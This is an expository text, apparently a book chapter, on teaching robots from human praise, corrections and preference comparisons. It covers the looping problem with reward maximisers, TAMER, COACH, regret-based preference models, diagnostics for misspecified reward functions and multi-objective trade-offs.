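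For this to work, people have to be able to see what the robot intends. Thomaz and colleagues planned to have Sophie look back and forth between objects when several actions seemed equally good. This openness may also affect how people feel about a robot they teach. In a doctoral thesis on teachable robots in education, Tarakli (2026) found that people who were more involved in the teaching felt more invested in it. Whether they viewed the robot positively, however, depended strongly on its transparency and behaviour.

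### Rewards for going in circles

Even when people do judge past actions, a robot that treats their judgements as reward can learn the wrong thing. *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a dog, Fido, whose owner praises him for walking up the path towards the house and scolds him for trampling the garden. If Fido only wants to collect as much praise as possible, when he reaches the door he should cut back through the garden, take the scolding and walk up the path again instead of going in.

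The researchers tested whether people give feedback with this flaw. In the first experiment, 39 people each saw 24 different virtual dogs take one step each, covering every possible move on a small grid. They responded on a scale from a mild shock through scolding, doing nothing and praise to a few treats, which the researchers coded from −1 to +1. The researchers added up each person's responses around a six-step loop. The total averaged +1.20 and was positive for 36 of the 39 people.

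With a reward of +1.20 per lap and a discount factor of 0.99 per step, a learner values endless circling at about 20. The proper route to the door takes six steps and would be worth less than 6 even with the maximum reward at every step, so the learner never goes in. When the researchers asked, 92% of people said that a dog would rather have two scoldings followed by four praises than nothing at all, which is evidence against the idea that people give feedback like this because they assume dogs don't think ahead.

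In the second experiment, 37 people trained one dog over eight days. The dog followed a script in which it improved, behaved perfectly on days six and seven, and walked the loop on day eight. Of the 37 people, 24 gave net positive feedback for the loop, with an average of +0.67. Feedback for correct steps had shrunk over the days but was still positive. Teaching a single learner over time is closer to what happens with a household robot, and about a third of people in this setting did not reward the loop overall.

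In *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, Knox and Stone (2014) took feedback from 19 people who had trained a simulated car to rock its way up a hill. They fitted a reward model to each person's feedback and had a learning algorithm maximise the reward that the model predicted. With no discounting, all 19 models led to the worst possible performance, and with a discount factor of 0.99, 18 did. The five cars they inspected were all going round in circuits. But the trainers had taught a learner that considered only immediate feedback, and they may have adapted to it.

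Knox and Stone therefore ran a second study in which people trained an agent live in a maze, with discount factors from 0 to 1. Of the trainers, 86.6% created a loop with a net positive reward, and agents reached the goal less often as the discount factor rose. With discount factors of 0.99 and 1, most trainers tried to compensate by punishing more than they praised. One person in the 0.9 group reported that the robot responded only to punishment.

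A designer can avoid this problem by setting the discount factor to 0, so that the robot considers only the feedback it expects for its next action. The user then has to teach every step, and the robot never learns the goal behind them. Knox and Stone also tried sending the agent back to the start whenever it reached the goal, without interrupting the rewards, so that reaching the goal no longer cut off future praise. Performance was then generally good at every discount factor below 1, and with high discount factors people could teach the agent where the goal was. This worked for an agent that could replan over the entire maze many times per step. When the agent mostly updated its estimates for places near its current position, as many practical algorithms do, the surplus of praise caused problems again.

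### Praise as a comment on the action

Ho and colleagues explain the loops by arguing that teachers use praise to communicate. In their action-feedback model, praise means an action was correct in that state and punishment means it was wrong. A learner that interprets feedback this way doesn't total it, so it gains nothing by repeating a loop.

This model fits many teachers, but far from all. When the researchers grouped people in the first experiment by their pattern of responses, 17 rewarded correct steps and punished incorrect ones, as the model predicts. Another 17 praised the dog for being on the path even when it was walking away from the door, which neither model predicts. Ho and colleagues call this state training. These people didn't seem to have misunderstood the task, since 12 of them had mentioned going to the house when asked about it beforehand. The remaining five formed a mixed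 group, which included the only person whose feedback would have suited a reward maximiser.

State training causes problems under both readings. A reward maximiser could pace up and down the path for ever, while an action-feedback learner would conclude that both directions are correct. Ho and colleagues suggest that these teachers may have been trying to teach an intermediate behaviour first. The teachers may also have been judging two things separately, keeping off the garden and reaching the house, although the experiment can't settle this.

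TAMER, which picks the action with the highest predicted feedback, was built on a similar reading. Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, reason that an attentive trainer has already considered where an action will lead, so the robot doesn't need to add up future feedback. After each piece of feedback $h$, TAMER moves its prediction for the recent action towards $h$. If the trainer gives no feedback, TAMER leaves the prediction unchanged, because they may have stopped watching.

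Policy shaping treats praise as evidence about which policy the teacher has in mind. In a simple version, the robot assumes that each comment is right with some fixed probability, say 80%. If it starts out 50% sure that an action is correct, one "good" raises this to 80% and a second to 94%, while one "good" and one "bad" cancel out. The robot can combine the result with what it has learned from a pre-programmed reward. The older approach, reward shaping, adds the person's feedback to the pre-programmed reward. *Interactively Shaping Robot Behaviour with Unlabeled Human Instructions* (Najar, Sigaud and Chetouani, 2020) reports that policy shaping has generally worked better, because it leaves the reward function unchanged and so avoids convergence problems.

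Standard versions of TAMER and policy shaping assume that people judge an action the same way regardless of how the robot has been behaving. Knox and Stone already doubted this in their 2009 paper. They expected trainers to raise their standards as the agent improved, and recommended learning methods that could adapt to such changes.

### Praise for getting better

MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, tested whether people judge the same step differently depending on the learner's past behaviour. They asked people online to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow tile as fast as possible without crossing the green ones. A "bad" dog walked straight through the green, an "alright" dog avoided it by a needlessly long route, and a "good" dog took the shortest clean route. The researchers told participants which kind of dog they had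 and showed them examples. Each dog behaved as described for two runs, then took the alright route in the third. People rated each step from −50 to 50.

The first step of the third run was therefore the same for everyone. People whose dog had been bad gave that step an average of +9.8, while those whose dog had been alright gave it −18.3 and those whose dog had been good gave it −10.8.

MacGlashan and colleagues explain the change of sign with the advantage function, a standard quantity in reinforcement learning. Let $Q^\pi(s,a)$ be the return the robot can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows its current policy $\pi$. Let $V^\pi(s)$ be the return it can expect if it follows $\pi$ from the start, which is the average of the $Q$ values weighted by how often it takes each action. The advantage is the difference:

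$$A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s).$$

Suppose the bad, alright and good first steps lead to runs worth 0, 6 and 10. If a dog always takes the bad step, $V = 0$ and the alright step has an advantage of 6. If the dog always takes the good step, $V = 10$ and the alright step has an advantage of −4.

| Dog's habit | $V$ | Advantage of the alright step | Average feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 0 | +6 | +9.8 |
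| Alright | 6 | 0 | −18.3 |
| Good | 10 | −4 | −10.8 |

The advantage function also explains why people praise a dog less as it improves. If the dog takes the good step with probability $p$ and the alright step otherwise, then $V = 6 + 4p$ and the good step has an advantage of $4(1 - p)$. This advantage falls from 4 when the dog has never taken the good step to 2 when it does so half the time, and to 0.4 when it does so nine times in ten.

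People's feedback matches the advantage function only approximately. An alright dog that takes the alright step has an advantage of 0, yet people punished it at least as harshly as a good dog that had made a mistake, though the difference wasn't statistically significant. They may have run out of patience with a dog that wasn't improving, or judged it against the best route. In Ho and colleagues' second experiment, people also kept praising correct steps on days six and seven, when the dog was already perfect and the advantage was 0. The advantage function still predicts the direction of the changes in feedback, which a fixed label for each action can't do.

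People can give this kind of feedback only if they know how the robot usually behaves. MacGlashan and colleagues told people this directly, but a user at home has to work it out by watching. Ho and colleagues' results suggest that people can do so, since their participants' daily ratings of the dog's ability had an average correlation of 0.93 with its true level.

### Learning from advantages

MacGlashan and colleagues turned this idea into an algorithm, COACH, short for Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans. Actor-critic methods normally have two parts, an actor that chooses actions and a critic that estimates how much better or worse each action was than expected. In COACH, the person replaces the critic. If $\theta$ stands for the numbers that determine the robot's policy, $f$ for the person's feedback and $\alpha$ for a small step size, each piece of feedback changes the policy by

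$$\Delta\theta = \alpha \, f \, \frac{\nabla_\theta \pi(s,a)}{\pi(s,a)}.$$

The gradient $\nabla_\theta \pi(s,a)$ is the direction in which to change $\theta$ to make the action more likely. Praise moves $\theta$ in that direction, punishment moves it in the opposite direction, and silence leaves it unchanged. Dividing the gradient by $\pi(s,a)$ keeps frequent actions from becoming more likely just because they receive more feedback.

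Suppose a robot chooses between two actions with a logistic rule and is equally likely to take either. With $\alpha = 1$, a single reward of +1 raises the probability of the action it has just taken from 50% to 62%.

If people's feedback equals the advantage on average, these updates follow the gradient of the expected return, and the robot converges to a policy that no small change can improve. This still holds if the person adds an amount that depends only on the state, because that amount cancels out on average. In theory, then, a trainer who adds an encouraging extra point to all feedback does no lasting harm, whereas a robot that treats feedback as reward to maximise might circle forever to collect the extra points.

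Najar and colleagues suggest that a user could struggle to correct a settled habit. If the robot in the example takes a bad action 99% of the time, one punishment lowers this only to 98.99%. Their own method leaves out the gradient factor to avoid this problem.

MacGlashan and colleagues tried COACH on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera that chose an action every 33 milliseconds. The trainer used a game controller with buttons for +1, −1 and +4. People take roughly 0.2 to 0.8 seconds to react, so the robot applied feedback to what it had been doing about 0.2 seconds earlier, and less strongly to what came before. The influence of +1 and −1 halved with every 0.45 seconds further back, while the influence of +4 halved only over nearly four minutes, so the trainer could use it to reward a whole sequence at once. The robot's version of the update changed the action preferences directly,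 without the factor that worried Najar and colleagues.

With COACH, the robot learned five behaviours, each in under two minutes. Three were simple: following a pink ball, keeping a set distance from it and hiding from it. The other two required the trainer to build on earlier lessons. For example, to teach the robot to drive to a cylinder, the trainer first taught it to follow the ball, used the ball to lure it to the cylinder, and then pressed +4. TAMER learned the three simple behaviours but failed on the other two. The trainer was one of the paper's authors and used techniques that COACH was designed to support, so the trial shows what an expert can do with the method but provides little evidence of how ordinary users would fare.

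MacGlashan and colleagues also constructed a case in which praise makes a robot trained with TAMER abandon a correct behavior. They used many rapid rewards to teach the robot to stay still when it saw the ball and to drive forward when it saw only the cylinder. When it saw both, it correctly stayed still. The trainer rewarded this once, and the robot drove forward. Suppose TAMER had learned from the rapid rewards to predict 5 for staying, and predicted 3 for driving. A single reward of 1 lowers the prediction for staying, and once that falls below 3, the robot drives. Under COACH, any positive reward for staying makes staying more likely. The difference matters in ordinary use because people praise less as a robot improves, and TAMER can respond by lowering its predictions for behavior that is still correct.

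### Comparing clips of unfinished work

Designers who use comparisons also have to decide what a person is judging. People often compare short clips rather than entire runs, and the usual approach applies the Bradley-Terry model to the sum of rewards within each clip. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) argue that people also consider the state the robot is in when a clip ends.

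In a simple example, a robot loses 1 point for every step until it reaches a goal, and a person compares two clips of two steps each. The robot moves toward the goal in the first clip and away from it in the second. The rewards in each clip sum to −2, so the standard model predicts a 50–50 split, although nearly anyone would pick the first.

Knox and colleagues replace the sum with regret, the amount of return that the robot gives up by not acting optimally. When actions have predictable results, the regret of a clip is

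$$\text{regret} = V^*(\text{start}) - \big(\text{sum of rewards} + V^*(\text{end})\big),$$

where $V^*$ is the best return the robot can get from a state. If the robot starts four steps from the goal, $V^*(\text{start}) = -4$. The clip that heads for the goal ends two steps away from it, so its regret is $-4 - (-2 - 2) = 0$. The other clip ends six steps away, and its regret is $-4 - (-2 - 6) = 4$. Using the difference in regret in the same logistic formula gives a 98% chance that the person picks the first clip.

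The two models can also predict opposite preferences. In another example from Knox and colleagues, one clip shows a car speeding towards a brick wall that it hasn't hit yet, and the other shows a car escaping a crash with a scrape. Only the scrape incurs a penalty, so the summed model ranks the clip of the car about to crash higher.

Regret is the negative of the advantage, summed over the clip. It measures advantage against the best possible policy, while COACH measures it against the robot's current policy. A dog that performs moderately well has the same regret however well it performed before, so the regret model can't reproduce the change of sign in people's feedback that MacGlashan and colleagues found. The regret model suits someone comparing two clips on a screen, while COACH's interpretation suits someone watching a learner improve.

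Knox and colleagues prove that the regret model is identifiable. If people answered every possible comparison infinitely often according to regret, a designer could recover a reward function with the same optimal policies as the true one. A clip has zero regret if every action in it is optimal and positive regret otherwise, so the highest-ranked clips are exactly the optimal ones. These clips show which actions are optimal in each state, so any reward function that reproduces all the answers must have the same optimal policies.

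The summed model has no such guarantee, and Knox and colleagues give three kinds of counterexample:

- If people answer without any noise, the ranking of outcomes can hide how much is at stake. Suppose a robot can play safe for 0 or take a gamble that is equally likely to win some amount or lose 10. The gamble is worth taking if the win pays 11 but not if it pays 9. Either way, a person who compares totals ranks winning above playing safe and playing safe above losing, so her answers can't settle whether the robot should gamble.
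- If runs can differ in length, adding a constant to every step's reward can change the best policy, but it changes no answer about clips of equal length. Change −1 per step to +1, and a robot that used to hurry to the goal will avoid it.
- If each clip is a single step, the answers contain no information about the discount factor.

To test the models on people, Knox and colleagues collected 1,812 preferences from 50 participants. The task was to steer a delivery van across a 10-by-10 grid to its destination, worth +50, without hitting a sheep, worth −50. The regret model predicted people's choices better, and the reward functions it learned generally led to better driving. It did so even though the researchers had tried to help the summed model. With the clips they first chose, the summed model had produced policies worse than moving at random, so they collected a second batch specifically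 to improve its results.

People may not judge by regret in every task. The model assumes that they can recognise good decisions, which is harder in an unfamiliar task. It also assumes that they prefer a sensible decision with an unlucky result to a foolish one with a lucky result, such as buying a winning lottery ticket. Knox and colleagues think people can judge either way, depending on their training and how the designer asks the question. The delivery study doesn't show whether people's own wishes fit a reward function, because the researchers taught participants the rewards in dollars beforehand and excluded those who scored poorly on a test of the task.

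### Using a learned advantage as a reward

A designer may fit the summed model to answers that follow regret. In the goal example, the numbers that fit those answers are advantages, which are 0 for a step towards the goal and −2 for a step away from it. A robot that always takes the step with the highest number still acts correctly. So does a robot that adds the numbers up as rewards, as long as they stay at 0 and −2, because no run can total more than 0 and only the best runs reach 0.

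But all the clips are the same length, so the fit could also return 1.5 and −0.5, which predict exactly the same answers. The robot then earns 6 for walking four steps to the goal, where the run ends. It earns 1 each time it steps away and back, and it can repeat this indefinitely, as in Fido's loop. A model that predicts people's answers very well can therefore still produce a robot that never finishes. The designer can prevent this by making every run last equally long, or by shifting the numbers so that the best action in each state scores 0.

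Learned advantages also depend on the layout of the room in which people gave their answers. If someone moves a table into the robot's path, the best step changes, but the learned advantage is still highest for the old one. A reward of −1 per step until the robot reaches the goal stays correct, and the robot can use it to plan a new route.

### Telling a change of standard from a change of situation

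COACH and the regret model change how a robot interprets feedback, but both still assume that the person has a single reward function. TAMER and policy shaping similarly assume a single target behaviour. None of these methods works for the hospital manager who judges a wheelchair by its monthly averages, because her opinion of one trip depends on all the others.

Designers more easily overlook a user whose wishes depend on the situation. Suppose a user praises the arm for taking the long way round the laptop on Monday, when her cup is full, and scolds it for the same route on Friday, when the cup is empty. If the robot doesn't record how full the cup is, a designer who has read MacGlashan and colleagues could easily conclude that the arm has improved since Monday and the user has raised her standards. The designer can test this by controlling the robot's behaviour, as MacGlashan and colleagues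 did with their scripted dogs. She keeps the policy fixed, shows the user the same route with a full cup and with an empty one, and checks whether the feedback still changes.

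## Checking whether one reward function fits a person's answers

The test with the full and the empty cup works because the designer already suspects that the cup affects the person's answers. More often, she has a few dozen answers and a fitted reward function that mispredicts some of them, but no guess about why. The Bradley-Terry model treats every wrong prediction as noise, so she has to look for patterns in the errors herself.

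### How a pattern turns into noise

Suppose the robot keeps asking a user to choose between two routes that differ only in how far they stay from the stove. When the stove is hot she cares strongly about this. The wide route scores 2 higher for her, and she picks it 88% of the time. When the stove is cold she doesn't care at all, and she picks it 50% of the time. If the stove is hot for half of the questions, she picks the wide route 69% of the time overall. The Bradley-Terry formula, run backwards, converts this share $p$ into a difference in reward:

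$$R(\text{wide}) - R(\text{close}) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \ln\frac{0.69}{0.31} = 0.8.$$

The true difference is 2 or 0, never 0.8. The robot will pass too close to a hot stove and make unnecessary detours around a cold one.

Suppose a woman and a man share the kitchen and the robot doesn't record who is answering. She prefers the wide route by a reward difference of 2, while he prefers the close route by the same amount because the wide one crosses the worktop where he chops vegetables. If she answers 60% of the questions and he answers 40%, they choose the wide route 0.6 × 88% + 0.4 × 12% = 58% of the time, so the robot infers a reward difference of 0.3.

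In both kitchens, the fitted model describes one hesitant person who mildly prefers the wide route. That description could be accurate, but the designer can't tell from these totals. Asking more questions of the same kind would only increase the robot's confidence in its estimate of 0.8 or 0.3.

### Repeating questions

The easiest check is to ask some questions twice, with the two videos swapped left to right and enough time in between that the user doesn't remember her answer. Someone who picks an option with probability $p$ gives the same answer both times with probability $p^2 + (1-p)^2$.

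| Who is answering | Picks the wide route | Gives the same answer twice |
|---|---|---|
| One hesitant person, difference 0.8 | 69% | 57% |
| One person who cares only when the stove is hot | 69% | 79% hot, 50% cold |
| One hesitant person, difference 0.3 | 58% | 51% |
| Two people with opposite preferences | 58% | 79% each |

If the designer asks 20 questions twice, each of the two housemates should give the same answer both times to about 16 of them, and a hesitant person to about 10. She has to repeat each question to the same person, with the stove in the same state. Otherwise, differences between the housemates or between stove states will look like inconsistency.

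Repeated questions also give an upper limit on any model's accuracy. If a user gives the same answer a fraction $a$ of the time, no model can correctly predict more than $(1 + \sqrt{2a - 1})/2$ of her answers on average, which is 88% when $a$ is 79%. But consistency doesn't prove that she has a reward function. A user who picks whichever route wins on more criteria may never contradict herself on a repeated question, even if she prefers route A to B, B to C, and C to A.

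### Predicting answers the model hasn't seen

Next, the designer fits the reward function to some of the answers and uses it to predict the rest. Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback*, did this with ten extra, randomly generated questions for each participant.

The obvious score is the share of answers that the model predicts correctly. This works in the shared kitchen, where a model that always predicts the wide route is right 58% of the time, against a ceiling of 88%. But for the user with the hot and cold stove, the score can't distinguish that model from one that takes the stove into account, because both would be right 69% of the time, averaged over 88% of the hot answers and 50% of the cold ones.

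Wilde and colleagues used the log-likelihood instead, which is the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the answers people actually chose. This score does detect the effect of the stove, because a model that predicts 88% and 50% scores higher than the simpler one, which predicts 69% every time. The user's choices are typically about six times as likely under the model that includes the stove after 20 answers, and nearly 8,000 times as likely after 100. Wilde and colleagues warn that a log-likelihood has no direct meaning on its own, so it is better for comparing models than for judging one. They also warn that when answers are very noisy, a wrong prediction lowers a model's score only slightly.

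If the robot learns from corrections, the designer can check whether its model predicts when the user will step in. In *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026) used 876 corrections from 120 people to train models on both the robot's behaviour before a correction and the correction itself. The earlier behaviour is evidence because people presumably step in after watching things get worse. It was particularly useful for predicting when people would make corrections, while the corrections were particularly useful for inferring the person's goal. Combining the two worked well for both purposes, even for people outside the training data. A reward function that explains how a user corrects the robot but not when she does so may omit whatever prompted her to step in.

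### Splitting the errors by situation and by person

Noise should be spread evenly across situations, but the errors in the stove example depend on the stove's temperature. The model predicts 69% in every situation, which is 19 points too low when the stove is hot and 19 points too high when it is cold.

Finding this takes more answers than one might expect. Ten answers with a hot stove and ten with a cold one would typically split 9–1 and 5–5. If the stove made no difference, chance would still produce a gap at least that large about one time in seven. With 20 answers of each kind, splitting 18–2 and 10–10, that falls to about one time in 70. The designer should also avoid testing every split she can think of. If she tests ten irrelevant aspects at the usual 5% threshold, she has a 40% chance of wrongly concluding that at least one matters. It is safer to write down a few likely causes first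 and confirm any finding with fresh answers.

The robot can split answers by person only if it knows who is answering. If it doesn't, asking people to rank several routes can help separate one person's answers from another's.

After finding the stove, the designer has to make the weight on clearance depend on the stove's temperature. Adding the temperature to the weighted sum as a separate feature would not change which route scores higher, because both routes pass the same stove and the temperature would add the same amount to each.

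### Looking for circles that always run the same way

No reward function, whatever its features, fits a user who prefers route A to B, B to C, and C to A. But one circular set of answers is weak evidence of such preferences, because noisy answers can also be circular. If three routes are spaced 1 apart in reward, the Bradley-Terry model predicts circular answers about 13% of the time, and someone who answers at random gives them 25% of the time.

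The direction of the circles is much more informative. Under the model, the odds of picking X over Y are $e^{R(X)-R(Y)}$. Going round a circle, the differences in reward add up to zero, so the odds multiply to 1:

$$P(X \succ Y)\,P(Y \succ Z)\,P(Z \succ X) = P(Y \succ X)\,P(Z \succ Y)\,P(X \succ Z).$$

Noise in a user's answers produces circular preferences equally often in both directions (A over B, B over C and C over A, or the reverse). If the answers form eight circles in one direction and none in the other, the odds against noise alone producing that split are more than 100 to 1.

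This check has to come after the answers are split by person, because a group can have circular preferences even when none of its members do. If three people rank routes X, Y and Z in the orders XYZ, YZX and ZXY, then X beats Y, Y beats Z, and Z beats X, each by two votes to one. Pooling one person's answers across several situations can also produce circular preferences.

### When a feature is missing

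Some users give the same answer when a question is repeated and show no one-way circles, yet the model predicts their answers poorly in every situation the designer thought to check. Such a user may be responding to something the features leave out, such as motor noise. If the designer suspects a particular missing feature, she can measure it on each route, add it to the model and check whether the model then gives the held-out answers a higher probability. If she has no suspect, she can fit a model without fixed features and check whether it predicts better.

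Mehta and Losey made this kind of comparison in *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction*. Ten simulated people taught a real arm to reach a goal while staying near a table, avoiding a laptop or keeping a cup upright. Each gave one demonstration and 19 corrections. One learner could weight only the features it was given. When its only feature was distance to the goal, it had to treat every push as evidence about that distance, even pushes meant to keep the arm away from the laptop.

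Mehta and Losey's own learner, a neural network that scores the robot's states directly, ended with lower regret on the laptop and cup tasks, but the difference on the table task wasn't statistically significant. With the full list of features, the fixed-feature learner did better on the cup task, and the two didn't differ significantly on the others. A designer can use this comparison as a rough test of the features. If a flexible model beats the weighted sum on held-out data, the features are probably inadequate. If it doesn't, the features may be good enough, or there may be too little data to tell. Because the simulated people followed a reward function, the experiment isolates the effect of a missing feature from the other ways real people depart from the model.

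### Learning less from what the robot can't explain

A robot can also check for a missing feature while it is working. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) does this with the coefficient $\beta$, which represents how reliable a person is. Most systems fix $\beta$ in advance. This method fixes the overall size of the weights instead and estimates $\beta$ from each demonstration or push. The estimate is high for weights that explain what the person did. If it is low for every set of weights, none of them explains the input, and the robot can stop and ask, or ignore the input.

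In a test of this method, 12 people guided a seven-joint arm carrying a cup of coffee from a shelf to a table, past a laptop. The robot's reward function included efficient movement, closeness to the table and distance from the laptop. When participants tried to avoid the laptop, 10 of the 12 demonstrations gave high confidence in the right weights. When they tried to keep the cup away from their own bodies, which the reward function did not account for, the robot's belief spread across all the weights at the lowest values of $\beta$.

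In other trials, with a different starting position, some of the paths that avoided the person's body also avoided the laptop, and the robot concluded with high confidence that the person cared about the laptop. The robot made the opposite error with a feature that it did know. Participants who wanted the cup close to the table lowered it gradually, but under the feature's definition it was best to lower the cup at once and then slide it along. A single demonstration therefore looked poorly explained, although the robot could infer the right weights from all 12 together.

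Corrections call for a faster method, because the arm is moving. The robot compares the person's push $u$ with the gentlest push $u^*$ that would have changed its known features by the same amount:

$$\hat\beta = \frac{k}{2\lambda\left(\lVert u \rVert^2 - \lVert u^* \rVert^2\right)},$$

where $k$ is the number of dimensions in which a person can push and $\lambda$ is the cost of effort. Suppose the robot knows only about height. A push of 3 units down and 1 sideways has a squared size of 10, and 3 units straight down, with a squared size of 9, would have had the same effect on height. The wasted effort is 1. A push of 3 down and 4 sideways wastes 25 − 9 = 16, so $\hat\beta$ is a sixteenth as large. The person was probably trying to do something other than change the height.

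Bobu and colleagues used corrections from 12 more people, whose aims they knew, to convert $\hat\beta$ into a probability $q$ that the known features explain a push. The robot multiplies the usual change in the weights by $q$, so it learns from the push in full at $q = 1$ and not at all at $q = 0$.

In the final study, 12 people corrected an arm that carried a cup too high or at the wrong angle. The robot's model included the feature that needed correcting in only half of the tasks. In the other half, the ordinary rule learned from side effects of the correction, so someone who twisted the cup upright could alter the weight on height by accidentally moving the cup up or down. Scaling the update significantly lowered regret when the feature was missing and made no detectable difference when it was included. Participants also reported less unintended learning. They didn't rate the robot as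 better at completing the task or at understanding them, which makes sense because a robot that disregards a push still hasn't learned to hold the cup upright.

A low $\beta$ has several possible causes. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish a missing feature from a wrong model of how people give feedback, and that with a flexible reward function a missing feature can look like slight noise. The method also can't distinguish a pattern in the answers from carelessness. If the two routes differ by one unit of weighted clearance, pooling the hot and cold answers lowers the fitted $\beta$ from 2 to 0.8, as careless answers would. If $\beta$ is low but the user gives the same answers when questions are repeated, the fault is probably in the model.

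### Questions that reveal the cause

To find out what is missing, the designer can ask people to show on a slider how strongly they prefer one route. If the slider reaches its end at a reward difference of 4, a hesitant person with a difference of 0.8 will put it at about 0.2 every time. The user with the stove will put it at 0.5 when the stove is hot and at 0 when it is cold. One of the two housemates will put it at 0.5 and the other at −0.5. The slider positions show patterns that are lost when choices are only totaled.

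Wilde and colleagues ran two online studies, with 18 and 14 people, in which participants taught a robot arm how to serve a drink by comparing pairs of routes. They answered either with a slider or by choosing one of the routes or "about equal". After ten questions of each type, the reward function learned from the slider gave significantly higher likelihood to the held-out answers than the one learned from choices. However, people didn't rate the resulting behaviour differently, and they found the choices slightly easier. Their slider positions were also noisier than the researchers had assumed in simulation, so the researchers thought their model of slider use might be inaccurate.

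The robot can also ask about single features. Basu, Singhal and Dragan proposed adding such questions to comparisons in *Learning from Richer Human Guidance* (2018). After a user picks the wide route, the robot might ask whether clearance or speed mattered more to her choice. If her answer changes depending on whether the stove is hot or cold, she has identified the situation that matters. Contextual feature queries build on this idea. The robot can ask only about features on its list, so these questions do little to reveal a missing one.

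In *PREDILECT*, Holk, Marta and Leite (2024) showed people pairs of videos of a robot making its way past three pedestrians, asked which they preferred and invited them to type why in their own words. GPT-4 matched each reason to a list of features and classified whether the person was pleased and whether the feature's value was high or low. The system then found the moment in the video where that feature was highest or lowest, and trained the reward function to score that moment higher if the person was pleased and lower if not.

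Two groups of 20 people each answered 400 questions in total. The robot trained on choices and reasons reached a reward just above 0.8, compared with about 0.6 for the robot trained on choices alone. People who had a preference gave a reason 61% of the time. GPT-4, which newer models have since surpassed, identified the right features in 86% of cases, but about 12% of the features it reported were ones the person hadn't mentioned.

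Participants' written reasons may be more useful for diagnosis than the trained robot. One participant liked a video because the robot was less close to hitting "a human/wall". The feature list contained distance to people but not distance to walls, so GPT-4 recorded the first and dropped the second. A designer who reads the reasons will notice the omission. She should still check that adding distance to walls improves predictions, because people's explanations of their choices can be wrong.

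The robot can also learn from what a person does while they work together. Candon, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Human Preferences over a Human-Robot Collaboration*, had people make pizzas with a robot arm that passed them ingredients. Participants could press a button to approve or disapprove of the robot's actions. Their method, PIE, also treats each of the person's own actions as a choice. If she puts the cheese on before the sauce, she probably wants the robot to pass the cheese first. PIE assumes one set of weights explains both how she acts and how she wants the robot to act.

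In simulation, combining buttons and actions reduced the error in the learned weights to 0.15, from 0.25 with buttons alone and 0.24 with actions alone. With 21 real participants the errors were much larger, at 0.85 for the combination, 1.01 for buttons and 0.91 for actions, and the overall effect of feedback type was not significant ($p = 0.07$). The robot's choices conflicted with people's preferences slightly less often when it learned from actions alone. Candon and colleagues urge caution about these results. A designer checking for a misfit could fit one set of weights to the buttons and another to the actions, then compare them. If the two sets differ, the designer may have misread one of the signals, or the user may want the robot to work differently from how the user works.

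### More realistic models and their cost

Lindner and El-Assady (2022), in *Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions*, argue that the usual model of a person as rational plus noise is too simple. They want models of human feedback to be personal, because people differ in personality and knowledge. For example, a novice who can't demonstrate a task may still judge it well. They also want the models to be contextual, because a doctor may assess a system's advice more carefully than someone using a phone assistant, and dynamic, because people learn, tire and lose interest during a session.

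The argument is mainly about how people give feedback, which can change while their wishes stay the same. A tired user answers more carelessly even though she hasn't changed her mind about the stove. Repeated questions can also help show this. If the consistency of her answers falls from 79% to 57% over an evening but she still favours the same routes, the robot should lower $\beta$ and keep the weights in the same proportions.

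Lindner and El-Assady's paper is a position statement with 18 research questions and no experiments. Researchers use simple models because they make learning tractable, and Lindner and El-Assady acknowledge the main objection to their proposal, that more realistic models would probably make learning harder. With the stove, for instance, it took 40 answers to establish with reasonable confidence that one user's preference depended on one aspect of the kitchen. Bıyık and colleagues' robot needed 45 seconds to generate each question, and at that rate 40 questions would take half an hour.

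Few households would sit through these checks for every pattern a designer might suspect. The designer can run the full set with paid participants before the robot goes on sale, and use the results to decide which features and situations the model needs to include. At home, the robot then only needs to repeat a question occasionally and keep a running estimate of how well its model explains each push.

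## Modelling several criteria at once

Suppose the checks show that a wheelchair passenger cares about speed and comfort, but no fixed exchange rate between them predicts her answers. She may not know her rate, may change it from day to day, or may not trade at a fixed rate at all. The designer can then keep separate scores for speed and comfort and decide later how to combine them.

In multi-objective reinforcement learning, the robot receives a vector reward at each step, which is a list of numbers $(r_1, \dots, r_m)$ with one entry for each criterion. Each policy then has a list of returns instead of a single return.

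### Options that nothing dominates

One policy dominates another if it does at least as well on every criterion and better on at least one. The Pareto front is the set of policies that no other policy dominates. A user who prefers better results on every criterion has no reason to choose a policy outside the front.

In *PCHC*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) approximated such a front for a humanoid robot getting up after a fall. A robot that saves energy is easier to push over. They trained one policy that takes two weights as input, one for saving energy and one for resisting pushes, and tested each setting of the weights in 1,000 simulated runs.

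| Weight on energy | Weight on resisting pushes | Energy used | Still standing after strong pushes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 463 J | 62% |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 481 J | 68% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 518 J | 76% |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 583 J | 92% |
| 0 | 1 | 666 J | 97% |
| Earlier method with fixed weights | | 550 J | 69% |

None of the five settings dominates another, but equal weights dominate the earlier method, since the robot uses less energy and stays up more often. The weights are a poor guide to the results. Raising the weight on resisting pushes from 0.5 to 0.75 increases energy use by 65 J and prevents 16 falls in 100, while raising it from 0.75 to 1 increases energy use by another 83 J and prevents only 5 more. Because the weights mean little to a user, she should choose from a list of results like this one.

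Researchers usually compare whole fronts by their hypervolume, the area (or volume, with more criteria) between the front and a fixed bad result. If the bad result is (0, 0), a front with the options (1, 3) and (3, 1) covers an area of 5, and adding (2, 2) raises it to 6. A larger hypervolume means a better range of options, but the range may not include what a particular user wants.

### One policy for every trade-off

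A designer could train a separate policy for each set of weights, but the number of sets grows quickly with the number of criteria. If the weights sum to 1 and vary in steps of 0.25, there are 5 sets for two criteria and 70 for five.

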